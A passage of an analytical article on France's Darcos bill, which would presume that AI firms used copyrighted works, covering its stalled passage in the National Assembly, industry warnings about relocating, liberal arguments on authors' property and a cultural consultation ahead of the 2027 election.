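Opponents reply that the bill only shifts the impossible proof to AI firms. An opinion piece in Journal du Net, *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), warns that firms would have to prove a negative, that lawsuits would multiply and that French AI would suffer. For text, "impossible" is an exaggeration, because a firm that has kept its data can search it for a passage. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, already lets the public trace its models' answers to their training data.

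The objection is much stronger when applied to small firms. A French start-up might build a medical assistant on a model downloaded free from Meta or a Chinese company. The start-up may count as the provider of the system, but it has never seen the training data and can't search it. Lawmakers could make the original developer answer for the model, although a French court would struggle to get evidence from a developer in China.

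### Unanimous in the Senate, stuck in the Assembly

Senators of every party voted for the bill in April 2026, but scheduling then delayed it twice in the National Assembly. In June it was among the bills that deputies did not reach, according to Burnod's *Assemblée nationale* (2026). In the autumn the Socialists put it on the agenda for 19 November, a day reserved for their own proposals.

On such days the sitting ends at midnight, and any bill the deputies have not reached loses its place. Opponents can therefore block a bill by prolonging the earlier debates. On 17 November, Burnod's *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d’auteur* (2026) reported that the bill had slipped to seventh on the list. The next day the culture committee approved a compromise amendment (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*). First EPR, the group of Macron's party, and then the Rassemblement national (RN) tried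 to slow the bill down, the RN with a series of changes to amendments (Burnod, 2026, *PPL Darcos*). The sitting ended before the deputies could debate the bill.

In early December the bill still had no new date. The compromise may also make final passage harder, because both chambers must pass the same wording and a changed bill has to return to the Senate. La Scam had warned in April that a single amendment would make a final vote impossible. That overstates the risk, since the senators approved the bill unanimously and might well accept a modest change, but they would need to find time for it shortly before a presidential election.

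### Would AI leave France?

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has campaigned against the bill, citing technological sovereignty, competitiveness and defence. He would prefer a tax, according to Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d’auteur* (2026), another of that site's AI-written summaries. He has also warned that the law would affect where Mistral sets up its operations.

Anaël Baulard, an engineer in clean technology, developed this warning on 10 November in Atlantico's *Loi Darcos et IA, vers l’exil des data centers* (2026). He fears that the law would hit firms that train their models in France first and drive data centres abroad. He proposes that every AI firm in Europe pay a contribution, to avoid a mass of lawsuits.

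The bill does not distinguish between French and foreign providers, and OpenAI would have to answer in a French court for what ChatGPT shows French users. But Baulard has a point about training, because copyright is territorial. If a firm copied the novel onto servers in Virginia, a French judge may have to assess that copying under American law, which is often more favourable to AI firms. In Britain, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its main claim about training against Stability AI in 2025 because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place there.

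His argument is weaker for data centres in general. Many of them are used to store company files or answer users' questions, and moving those computers would not protect a firm from a lawsuit over its answers. Cheap low-carbon electricity would also remain a reason to build in France.

Industry representatives went further and warned that some models could disappear from the French market, though they named none, as Boero (2026) pointed out in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*. The warning has a precedent, since Meta withheld some models from the European Union in 2024. But the people defending the bill and the people calling for a boycott would react differently to a chatbot's withdrawal from France, because it would give the June signatories some of what they asked for but bring the novelist no payment.

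### Authors' rights as property

A believer in free markets can side with authors here. In December 1847 Frédéric Bastiat, whom liberals also quote against regulation, told the Cercle de la librairie, the Paris book trade's association, that literary property was genuine property because people own what they create. His disciple Gustave de Molinari wanted it to last forever, like the ownership of land. By their reasoning, a firm that trains a model on a novel without permission has taken the novelist's property. Protecting property is one of the few jobs that nearly all liberals leave to the state.

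Some modern libertarians reject this view. The American patent lawyer Stephan Kinsella argues that property rights exist to settle conflicts over scarce things. A novelist whose book is copied still has the book, unlike someone whose bicycle is taken. A liberal who accepts that authors own their work could still object to the presumption, because someone who alleges a theft normally has to prove it.

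Mensch's tax is harder to defend on free-market grounds than a property right. France already has a similar levy on blank discs, phones and memory cards, which compensates creators for private copying. Such a levy avoids the problem of proof, but the state or a committee sets the price, and the novelist can't refuse or ask for more, as they could under a property right. Eight days before Baulard's article, Carbon had attacked taxes on AI in Contrepoints, so the free-market side doesn't agree on the alternative either.

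### A consultation until January

According to Satellifacts' *Création et IA* (2026), the cultural organisations that launched the consultation on 23 November come from books, music, the press, film, television, visual and digital arts, and live performance. Anyone can submit proposals and vote on them online until 17 January 2027. The organisers hope to influence public decisions and to measure what people expect.

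Sutton (2026), in *Face à l’essor des IA, le monde de la culture*, lists figures that accompany the campaign:

- By June 2026, AI had produced more than half of the tracks added each day to the French music service Deezer.
- AI threatens 24% of music creators' income by 2028 and 21% in film and television, according to CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies.
- In a 2025 Cambridge survey, 39% of British novelists said AI had already reduced their income.

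The Deezer figure counts uploaded tracks, many of which may have hardly any listeners. The CISAC figure is a forecast by an organisation that represents the people who would lose money. The novelists' answers are more relevant, although a writer whose income falls can't always tell whether AI is the cause.

The consultation will be a poor measure of public opinion because the organisers invite people to help "defend" human works, which will mostly attract those who already want to. It could still produce practical proposals, such as labels for AI-made music, and show which ones both professionals and ordinary readers and listeners support.

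### Refusal in the 2027 campaign

No presidential candidate appears to have taken up the boycott or promised a general right to refuse AI. Mélenchon wants to regulate AI, Ruffin wants better terms for data centres, and Retailleau wants more AI, except for younger pupils. This is unsurprising, since so many voters use it. In November, even the Fondation Jean-Jaurès, a think tank close to the Socialists, took AI's presence in universities for granted. Its paper, *L'IA est bel et bien entrée dans l'atelier des mondes académiques*, discusses how academics can use AI ethically.

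Authors' rights have a better chance of becoming an election issue, and they don't divide the parties neatly into left and right. The Socialists put the Darcos bill on the agenda for their day. Darcos belongs to Horizons, the party of former prime minister Édouard Philippe, who announced in 2024 that he would run for president. Deputies from Macron's party and Marine Le Pen's slowed the bill down. When the consultation closes in January, its organisers will have a few months before the election to ask each candidate where they stand.
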